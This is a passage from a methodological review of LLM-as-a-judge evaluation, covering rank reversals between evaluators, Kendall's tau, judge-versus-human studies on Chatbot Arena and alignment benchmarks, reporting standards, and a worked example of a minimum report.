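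With more than two evaluators, the chance of finding a false reversal rises. In 1985, Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published a test that accounts for this, which they designed to check whether a drug helps some groups of patients and harms others. It squares the ratios and adds them up separately for positive and negative gaps. For a reversal to be significant at the 5% level, the smaller sum must exceed 2.71 for two evaluators, 4.23 for three or 6.50 for five. The test assumes that the evaluators' errors are independent, which is doubtful when they all judge the same responses, and positively correlated errors make false alarms more common. A safer rule is to divide the 5% among the evaluators. With five, one ratio must exceed 2.33 and another must fall below −2.33.

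If a reversal passes, the researcher should repeat the comparison on new prompts. A crossing that depends on the particular prompts may not recur.

### What Kendall's τ can and can't show

When a study compares several methods, researchers often use Kendall's τ to measure how closely two rankings of those methods agree. It equals one minus twice the share of pairs that the two rankings order differently. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average 0.

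Two methods form only one pair, so Kendall's τ can only be 1 or −1. With three methods, two random rankings match perfectly one time in six. With five, τ has a standard deviation of 0.41 for random rankings, so a value of 0.6 is weak evidence of any agreement between two evaluators.

τ also depends heavily on which methods the researcher includes. In the MT-Bench table, the GPT and Claude judges have a τ of 0.6 over all five models, because both put the two weakest models at the bottom. Over the three strongest models, the same judges' τ is −0.33. A paper could raise its τ simply by adding a poor baseline. And since τ ignores the size of the gaps, swapping two nearly equal methods lowers it as much as swapping two very different ones that are next to each other in the ranking. For a claim that one method beats another, the sign and standard error of that gap under each evaluator are more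 useful.

### A preregistered test on Chatbot Arena

Han and Kim tested how much rankings change with the judge. They took 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons, each with one human vote, covering 33 pairs drawn from nine finished models. Five LLM judges from three developers assessed every comparison in both orders. One preregistered hypothesis was that the median τ between the judges' rankings and the human ranking would exceed 0.8, but it was 0.67.

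Human votes showed a statistically clear winner for 23 of the 33 pairs. The last two columns of the table show how many of these pairs also had a clear winner according to each judge, and how often that winner matched the human one. Here κ is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters on individual comparisons.

| Judge | κ with human votes | τ with human ranking | Clear winners (of 23) | Matching the human winner |
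|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 14 | 7 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 21 | 20 |

Flash-Lite and Haiku agreed with individual votes only modestly, but they recovered almost the whole human ranking because many of their disagreements cancelled out. They also did better than the two larger Claude models, which shows that their preferences are closer to those of Arena voters, not that their verdicts are more correct.

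The nine-model ranking could not show whether the judges' disagreements with people were random or systematic, because every judge's τ was within the range that random errors would produce at its rate of agreement. A breakdown by developer showed consistent leanings that more prompts would not remove. On a scale where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, Opus scored Anthropic's models 0.10 higher than human voters did, Haiku scored them 0.10 lower, and Luna scored them 0.25 higher.

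Many researchers without human labels check a result by repeating it with a judge from another developer. Han and Kim tested this check with the three cheaper judges. On average, conclusions that two judges shared matched the human winner 90% of the time, compared with 80% for a single judge. All of the improvement came from pairs that included Luna. Pairing Haiku with Flash-Lite didn't help, because both were right about the same 22 comparisons and wrong about the same one. Luna shared only eight conclusions with each of them, and seven of the eight were right. Requiring agreement removed most of Luna's errors but left the other 15 of the 23 comparisons without an answer.

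These counts also show real rank reversals. Haiku found a clear winner in all 23 pairs and Luna in 14. They agreed on eight of those 14, and in the other six each clearly preferred a different model. Human voters preferred Haiku's choice in all six. Without the human votes, a researcher would have known that the judges disagreed, but not which one to believe.

More verdicts would not have made the weaker judges reliable. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts per pair to reproduce the human winner reliably on 22 of the 23 pairs, while human votes needed more than that on eight pairs. Luna failed to do so on 16 pairs at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, so that setting may be the cause rather than the model. The researchers dropped a planned sixth judge for practical reasons after seeing the Claude judges' results. With so few judges,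 the measured benefit of a second judge depends almost entirely on Luna, so its size is very uncertain.

The three cheaper judges' shared disagreements with voters are hard to interpret because each comparison has only one human vote. If every judge always picked the response most people prefer, and 16% of voters picked the other one, all three judges would disagree with the vote 16% of the time without sharing any bias. Han and Kim found some support for this explanation because joint disagreement was less common between models that people found easier to separate. Several votes on each comparison would show whether the voter was unusual or the judges shared a bias.

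### Alignment methods under several evaluators

Changing the question put to a judge can affect a comparison as much as changing the judge. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) trained one reward model on ratings from 1 to 7 and another on pairwise choices, both from GPT-3.5-Turbo. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca-7B. They then measured win rates against an older OpenAI model on 553 instructions, using both ratings and pairwise choices.

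| Evaluator | Reward models built on | Lead of the choice-trained version, judged by pairwise choices | Lead when judged by ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Alpaca-7B | +5.9 points | −0.7 points |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | RoBERTa-Large | +3.4 points | −5.7 points |

Each method did better when the evaluation used the same kind of judgment as its training data. With human raters, though, the ratings-trained version led by only 0.7 points on ratings, and the standard error of each lead could be as large as 3 points. This can fairly be read as a win for the choice-trained version on pairwise choices and a tie on ratings. GPT-3.5-Turbo's reversal is larger, but it also fails the crossing test if the standard errors are that large. The pattern is credible because its direction was the same on three separate sets of prompts and when the researchers fine-tuned Alpaca on the selected responses.

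Bansal and colleagues trace the effect to inconsistent judgments. Preferences inferred from people's ratings did not match their direct choices on 59% of pairs. In most of these cases one format gave a tie, and only 14% of pairs had opposite winners. The inconsistent pairs also tended to be closer in quality, which is where reversals are most likely.

A reversal between evaluator classes appears in *PolyAlign* (Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which trained four small language models with several methods in English and Chinese. Bucket-SFT is supervised fine-tuning that gives equal weight to each type of conversation, and HDPO is a version of DPO that also favours responses like those people give in similar situations. Human scores run from 1 to 5, while the judges' scores run from 0 to 100 and are averages over the four models.

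| Method | People, English | Qwen judge, English | Llama judge, English | People, Chinese | Qwen judge, Chinese | Llama judge, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned baseline | 3.75 | 58.4 | 57.6 | 3.70 | 63.4 | 62.3 |
| Ordinary SFT | 4.50 | 77.1 | 72.6 | 4.47 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| DPO | 3.30 | 71.6 | 67.2 | 3.18 | 59.0 | 57.5 |
| Bucket-SFT | 4.72 | 76.7 | 71.7 | 4.73 | 82.2 | 80.0 |
| HDPO | 4.81 | 64.0 | 67.9 | 4.79 | 65.3 | 72.3 |

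In English, people put DPO well below the untuned baseline, while both judges put it about 10 points or more above it. In Chinese, the judges and people both rated the models as worse after DPO. People ranked HDPO first in both languages, while the judges ranked it third or fourth.

This could come from the different instructions the evaluators received, rather than from a difference between people and LLMs. The human raters scored usefulness, answerability and naturalness on 100 responses per method and language, while the LLM judges used a rubric with eight dimensions, including safety. Having people and LLMs apply one rubric to the same responses would separate these explanations.

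For the Chinese version of the smallest Qwen model, the two judges also ranked HDPO and the baseline in opposite orders. The Qwen judge gave HDPO 59.8 and the baseline 66.5, while the Llama judge gave HDPO 83.3 and the baseline 65.5. On the other four methods for that model, the judges' scores were never more than 2.1 points apart. Sai Teja and colleagues suggest that general-purpose judges may give higher scores to a familiar assistant style. That could explain why judges differ from people, but not why two judges differ by 23.5 points on one method and hardly at all on the others. A split confined to one method is a reason to read the responses and the judges' raw output, since a formatting problem could cause it as easily as a real difference in how the judges rate responses.

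Some apparent reversals are only noise. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing which training comparisons people should label, with an LLM labelling the rest. All the models were trained with DPO. Thirteen people and the LLM judge DeepSeek ranked responses from four models to the same 96 requests. People gave the lowest average ranking to the model whose human-labelled comparisons were chosen at random, while DeepSeek ranked it first.

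DeepSeek's average ranks for the four models lay between 2.42 and 2.56. If it had ranked the responses at random, the difference between two average ranks would have had a standard error of about 0.19, so it showed no detectable preference. It also changed its winner on 42 of the 96 requests when the researchers reversed the order of the responses. The human averages ranged from 2.30 for the researchers' own method to 2.75 for random choice, a difference of about 2.4 standard errors, which is moderate evidence for the new method.

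The human ranking is also uncertain. On the 20 requests with more than one rater, raters agreed on about 48% of response pairs, roughly the rate expected from guessing. Ding and colleagues describe the sample as exploratory, and they selected some requests partly because the responses differed.

### When the order holds

Other comparisons hold when the evaluator changes. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, used steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding learned directions to its internal activations, to try to emphasise one value, such as social justice, without also emphasising others. Their score is the share of comparisons in which the steered response emphasises the intended value more than an unsteered one does, minus the same share averaged over the other values. With DeepSeek as the judge, correcting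 for overlap between the directions raised the score from 5.9 to 14.0 points.

When the researchers had GPT-4o rejudge all the methods, the corrected method scored 15.3 points, compared with 15.4 from the original judge. Yet the two judges agreed only moderately on individual comparisons (κ = 0.39). As with the best judges in Han and Kim's study, most of the disagreements must have favoured neither method. The ranking depends on the size of the effect relative to the judges' disagreement about it, and Pan and colleagues found an effect much larger than that disagreement.

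Whether the order of two methods is stable depends mainly on the size of the gap between them relative to √(2σ²_mj). In the *PolyAlign* results, every evaluator scored both forms of supervised fine-tuning above the untuned baseline, by at least 14 points on the judges' 100-point scale and 0.7 on the human one. The two forms were much closer to each other. People preferred Bucket-SFT by about a quarter of a point, while both judges scored ordinary SFT higher on average, by less than one point.

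The range of methods affects the overall ranking in the same way. Mahadik and colleagues' two judges, for example, disagreed about the order of DPO settings only for the smallest model, whose responses may have been too similar. A high rank correlation across a wide range of methods is weak evidence that judges agree on the order of the top two.

The question judges are asked can also affect how often rankings reverse. Pan's judges had to decide which response put more emphasis on a named value. Evaluators asked "Which response is better?" may each weigh accuracy, detail and style differently. A narrow question should therefore produce fewer reversals, but it supports a narrower claim, because more emphasis on social justice, for example, doesn't make a response better overall.

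### What each pattern allows a researcher to claim

A few evaluators can agree by chance. If two methods are equally good on average and each evaluator is independently as likely to favour one as the other, three evaluators will all favour the same method 25% of the time, and six will do so about 3% of the time. Evaluators with a shared bias agree more often than this, so unanimity among LLM judges is weaker evidence than unanimity in a smaller group that also includes people.

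When evaluators disagree, a majority vote or an overall average hides the disagreement instead of resolving it. Correcting the judge with error rates from a different method does not settle a reversal either, and it can widen a gap that already has the wrong sign. The table assumes that every evaluator judged both methods on the same prompts.

| Pattern | What to check | What the researcher may claim |
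|---|---|---|
| Same sign everywhere, similar size | Whether the average gap is clear of zero after allowing for variation between evaluators | B beats A for evaluators of the kinds tested, by about this much |
| Same sign everywhere, different size | Whether the evaluators use the scale differently; compare win rates as well as scores | B beats A, if the average gap is clear of zero; give the gain for each evaluator class, not one figure |
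| Reversal within a class | Whether the gaps pass the crossing test | If they fail, the reversal may be noise, and only a clear average gap supports a claim about the class. If they pass, members of the class disagree, and the claim must name the evaluators that prefer each method |
| Reversal between classes | Whether each class's average gap is clear of zero, and whether all classes answered the same question about the same responses | If both checks succeed, a separate claim for each class, such as "LLM judges prefer B and people prefer A". People decide a claim about human preference; a claim about correctness needs an answer key or careful expert checking |

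## What to report, and how to check a published claim

Most published comparisons name their judge but leave out much of what a reader needs to check the result. To measure this, Anand ran five search queries, fixed in advance, and found 628 papers from 2024 to 2026. Of 320 sampled at random, 227 used a judge to compare systems.

| What the paper does | Share of the 227 papers |
|---|---|
| Names the judge | 91.2% |
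| States the number of prompts | 70.0% |
| Reports any uncertainty | 45.8% |
| Gives the judge's exact version | 38.8% |
| States whether the researchers repeated the evaluation | 19.8% |
| Controls the order of the responses | 15.9% |

A language model coded the papers and had to quote a passage to support each answer. A person then coded 30 of them without seeing the model's answers, and the two agreed on 88.0% of entries (κ = 0.73). They disagreed about only one paper when coding whether the researchers had repeated the evaluation. The figures for uncertainty and judge versions are less certain. Anand puts the share of papers reporting any uncertainty at 46% to 67%, and in the 30 papers coded by both, the person found a judge version in 73% and the model in 53%. The figure for response order probably understates good practice, since papers that score one response at a time have no order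 to control.

Only 146 of the 227 papers, or 64%, state both the judge and the number of prompts. A reader needs both to estimate the measurement error.

Papers also seldom check their LLM judges against human ratings. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation. In 2025, 46% of the papers used LLM judges and 43% used human evaluation, but only 16%, about a third of those that used a judge, compared the judge with people.

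Some papers also check the judge where it is least likely to fail. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 multilingual papers, of which 23 compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language. One paper used a judge for dialogue in five languages but checked it only in English. Fifteen of the 33 relied on a single family of judge models.

### What existing standards ask about evaluators

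Several groups have proposed reporting standards. Most of these standards help a researcher describe or test one judge, but include little about how much a comparison would change with a different judge.

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 questions for anyone who uses an LLM judge. They cover the judge's version, access date, settings and prompt, whether the researchers used it alone or in a panel, and how they tested its validity and reliability. They also cover which other judges and prompts the researchers tried, and with what results. Honest answers about those alternatives would expose the inflation that Messing simulated, which arises when a developer tries ten configurations and reports the best.

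*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that assembles published results instead of asking researchers to fill in another form. It covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and shows the judge's configuration where the record includes one. It also flags missing settings. Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. A second flag marks scores that differ between sources by more than 5%, but it doesn't account for sampling error, so it can't be used to tell whether a difference between two judges is real or due to chance.

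The Minimum Viable Validation Protocol, which Norman and colleagues published in June 2026, has five steps:

1. Report a chance-corrected measure of agreement with people, such as κ.
2. Show each pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times with caching turned off.
4. Test it on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
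5. If the judge almost always repeats its verdicts, check the position bias before calling it reliable.

The last step matters because Qwen 3 8B, a small model, had the worst position bias of the 21 judges despite a test-retest reliability of 0.992. Ties need care in the first step. On MT-Bench, 85% agreement corresponded to a κ of about 0.48, and Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement. But if three verdicts were equally common, correcting for chance would lower 85% only to about 0.78. Much of the remaining drop probably comes from ties, which their percentage leaves out.

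Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared 33 judge configurations with workers' ratings of AI responses to workplace tasks. All 33 ordered the responses better than chance, but the share they rated acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, while the workers accepted 61.1%. A judge's severity cancels out when a paper compares two methods' average scores, but it can still distort a comparison of their pass rates. For example, if two methods each supply half the responses and a judge accepts 3.0% of the total, their pass rates can differ by at most 6 percentage points, however much better one method is.

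Lyu and Thompson's six-item standard therefore includes reporting the full distribution of scores and the pass rate at several thresholds. It also includes simple controls, which matter because a predictor that used only the words in each response ordered 64.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 65.8% for the best judge. Another item is to choose a judge on one set of data and confirm the result on another.

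The closest thing to an official American standard, NIST AI 800-2, is still a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on it until 31 March 2026, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft recognises two sources of variation, the randomness in a model's answers and the choice of test items, which leaves out the judge. The comment asks NIST to add a variance decomposition, but to separate an AI agent's consistent failures from its random ones rather than to measure the judge's effect. The statistical models in a separate NIST report, AI 800-3, do split the variance, though for benchmarks with answer keys. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of AI institutes, does not cover how to interpret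 results.

| Standard | Variance components | Universe of evaluators | Results by evaluator class |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLJ Cards (Chehbouni and colleagues) | No | No | Only through a general request for results that are not aggregated |
| Evaluation Cards (Reuel and colleagues) | No | No | No |
| Minimum Viable Validation Protocol (Norman and colleagues) | No, left to future work | No | No |
| Six-item standard (Lyu and Thompson) | No | No | Compares judges' scores with human ones, but does not ask for a separate gain from each class |
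| Recommendations by Anand | Indirectly, through the MDD | Yes | No |

### A minimum report

Nine entries would fill these gaps and fit on a page. The entries below use invented results for the earlier example, in which LLM judges, people and reward models compare DPO and PPO responses with those of the shared SFT model. The gain is DPO's win rate minus PPO's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

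| Entry | Invented comparison |
|---|---|
| Claim and universe | Current LLM judges prefer DPO's responses to everyday requests over PPO's, given this SFT model, preference data and tuning budget |
| Design | 3 training runs per method; 200 prompts; 6 LLM judges from 3 developers, both orders; 12 people on 75 of the prompts, 4 per prompt; 3 reward models that neither method used; exact versions and dates listed |
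| Gain by evaluator class | LLM judges +9 (3 to 15); people +5 (−4 to 14); reward models −1 (−13 to 11) |
| Method-by-evaluator interaction | σ²_mj about 3.2 squared points among LLM judges, whose gains ranged from +6 to +12 |
| MDD | 5.4 points for the LLM judges, including variation between training runs |
| Invariance checks | On the 75 shared prompts, the LLM judges' gain was 3 points above people's (−5 to 11). DPO's responses were 60 words longer; at equal length the LLM judges' gain was +6 |
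| Reversals | One reward model favoured PPO by 8 points; this does not pass the crossing test |
| Calibration data | Human labels for both methods on 75 prompts; PPI++ estimate of the human gain +6 (−3 to 14) |
| Released judgments | All 30,000, with identifiers for the prompt, response, evaluator and training run |

The six LLM judges' gains were +12, +9, +11, +6, +10 and +6. Their variance is 6.4, and the estimate of σ²_mj is half of that, or 3.2. This estimate is rough because there are only six judges. The standard deviation of their gains is 2.5 points, but the true value could be anywhere from 1.6 to 6.2.

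Three sources contribute to the error in the average gain:

- **Judges:** 6.4/6 = 1.1.
- **Prompts:** the gain varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 28 points, which adds 28²/200 = 3.9.
- **Training runs:** runs of the same method differ with a standard deviation of 2 points, which adds 2²/3 for each method, or 2.7.

These add up to 7.7, so the standard error is 2.8 points and the MDD is 1.96 times that, or 5.4 before rounding. The sum slightly overstates the error because more than one term includes some of the same noise. The interval around the gain is a little wider than the MDD because the study has so few judges and runs. If the team had resampled only the prompts, it would have reported a margin of 3.9 points.

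The gain among LLM judges is well above the MDD, so the stated claim holds. The team can't add that people prefer DPO, because the interval for the human ratings includes zero even after the PPI++ correction. It also can't say that people disagree with the judges. A fair abstract would report the judges' preference and that the human ratings were inconclusive.

The reward model that favoured PPO has a standard error of 3.5 points over prompts. Its gap is 2.3 standard errors below zero, short of the 2.54 that the crossing test requires with nine automatic evaluators. Leaving this model out of the report would still make the evaluators look more unanimous than they were. The length result also belongs in the report, because a third of the judges' gain is associated with longer responses, and readers may disagree about whether that third should count.

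### Reading a paper that discloses little

With two win rates and the number of prompts, a reader can check whether the choice of prompts alone could explain the gap. The paper doesn't need to report a standard deviation, because verdicts between 0 and 1 with an average of p have a variance of at most p(1 − p). As a typical claim, Anand gives a win rate of 34.5% instead of 31.8% on AlpacaEval. With 805 prompts, the standard error of that gap is at most

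√[(0.345 × 0.655 + 0.318 × 0.682)/805] = 0.023

or 2.3 points, assuming that the methods don't tend to do well on opposite prompts. The gap of 2.7 points is only 1.15 times as large. The true standard error is smaller if both methods do well on the same prompts, but the correlation between their results would have to exceed about 0.65 to make the gap significant.

Rubric scores are harder to check. For Anand's other example, a score of 7.4 instead of 7.2 on MT-Bench, the same kind of bound gives a margin of 1.3 points, which is too wide to be useful. A reader can instead use variance components from another study. On MT-Bench's 1–10 scale with 80 questions, the components from Anand's study imply an MDD of about 0.45 for a claim about one particular judge and 0.70 for a claim about current judges in general. The claimed gain of 0.2 is below both. The threshold may be lower for two closely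 related methods, so the reader should conclude only that the paper hasn't established the gain, not that there is none.

Readers can use a published agreement rate to bound how far a judge's bias could have moved a win rate. If the judge disagrees with people on 15% of the pairs in the comparison and the reported win rate is 58%, the human win rate could be anywhere from 43% to 73%. Only a reported win rate above 65% would guarantee that people prefer the same method. This bound applies only when the researchers measured agreement on the same comparison, so a paper that only cites GPT-4's 80% agreement on MT-Bench doesn't provide one.

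Some papers list scores from several judges without analysing the spread, but readers can analyse it themselves. Suppose three judges report gains of +6, +3 and +9. The average is +6 and the standard error is 3/√3, or 1.7. With only three judges, a 95% interval uses a multiplier of 4.30, so the margin is 7.5 points and the average gain could be zero for judges of this kind.

| What the paper reports | What a reader can work out | Conclusion to withhold |
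|---|---|---|
| Scores, but no prompt count | Which method scored higher | That the gap is more than noise |
| Win rates from one judge and a prompt count | The largest standard error the prompts could cause | That other judges would agree |
| The judge's agreement with people on the same pairs | The range of possible human win rates | That people prefer the method, unless its win rate is above 50% by more than the disagreement rate |
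| Both methods' scores from several LLM judges | The average gain and a margin that includes the judges | That people or reward models would agree |
| One training run per method | How the two trained models compare | That one method is better than the other |

A single-judge paper provides no bound on σ²_mj, so a reader who wants to know whether the gain would hold with a different judge needs independent results, which are rare. In the records behind *Evaluation Cards*, 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had scores from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences will be due to chance, but they are a good reason not to treat a single published score as settled.

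### What the extra reporting costs

Training six models and paying twelve raters for every comparison account for most of the design's cost, and few teams can do both. A team that can't afford one or both should narrow its claim. With one training run per method, it can report only that one trained model beat another. Without human ratings, it can report only what LLM judges prefer.

Adding LLM judges is much cheaper, since all the LLM judgments in the example design would cost at most about $100. A team that can pay for only one judgment per response can still rotate several judges across the prompts.

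A team can report most of the remaining entries at no extra cost. It already knows which judge it used, on what date, on how many prompts, in what order and how many times. It can state its universe of evaluators in a sentence, and calculate the gain for each evaluator and the standard error over prompts from the scores it has. Using a benchmark's own judging protocol also costs no more per judgment. In Anand's matched test on MT-Bench with 30 prompts, switching from the generic rubric to the native protocol cut the number of judges needed for a generalizability coefficient of 0.8 from 18 to 3.

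Researchers' time is a more serious constraint. Reuel and colleagues note that few people filled in the long forms that earlier documentation schemes asked for. A list of 45 questions carries the same risk. An analysis script can produce most of the numbers in the nine entries above, which leaves researchers to write the claim and the design by hand.

Some authors may also fear that fuller reporting will make their results look weaker than those of rivals who report less. Anand compared 60 published gains with the MT-Bench threshold. Among the 35 from papers that stated both the judge and the number of prompts, 40% exceeded the threshold, compared with 24% of the other 25. The difference of 16 percentage points has a standard error of about 12, so it doesn't show that better-documented claims are stronger, but it also doesn't support the fear that they are weaker.

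Releasing the judgments can raise privacy or licensing problems when the prompts come from real users. In that case, a team can publish the scores with identifiers in place of the text. Readers couldn't check for length bias or planted faults, but they could still recompute every variance component and gain. Posting the file is better than offering it on request, as Anand does, because readers can check the analysis without waiting for a reply.
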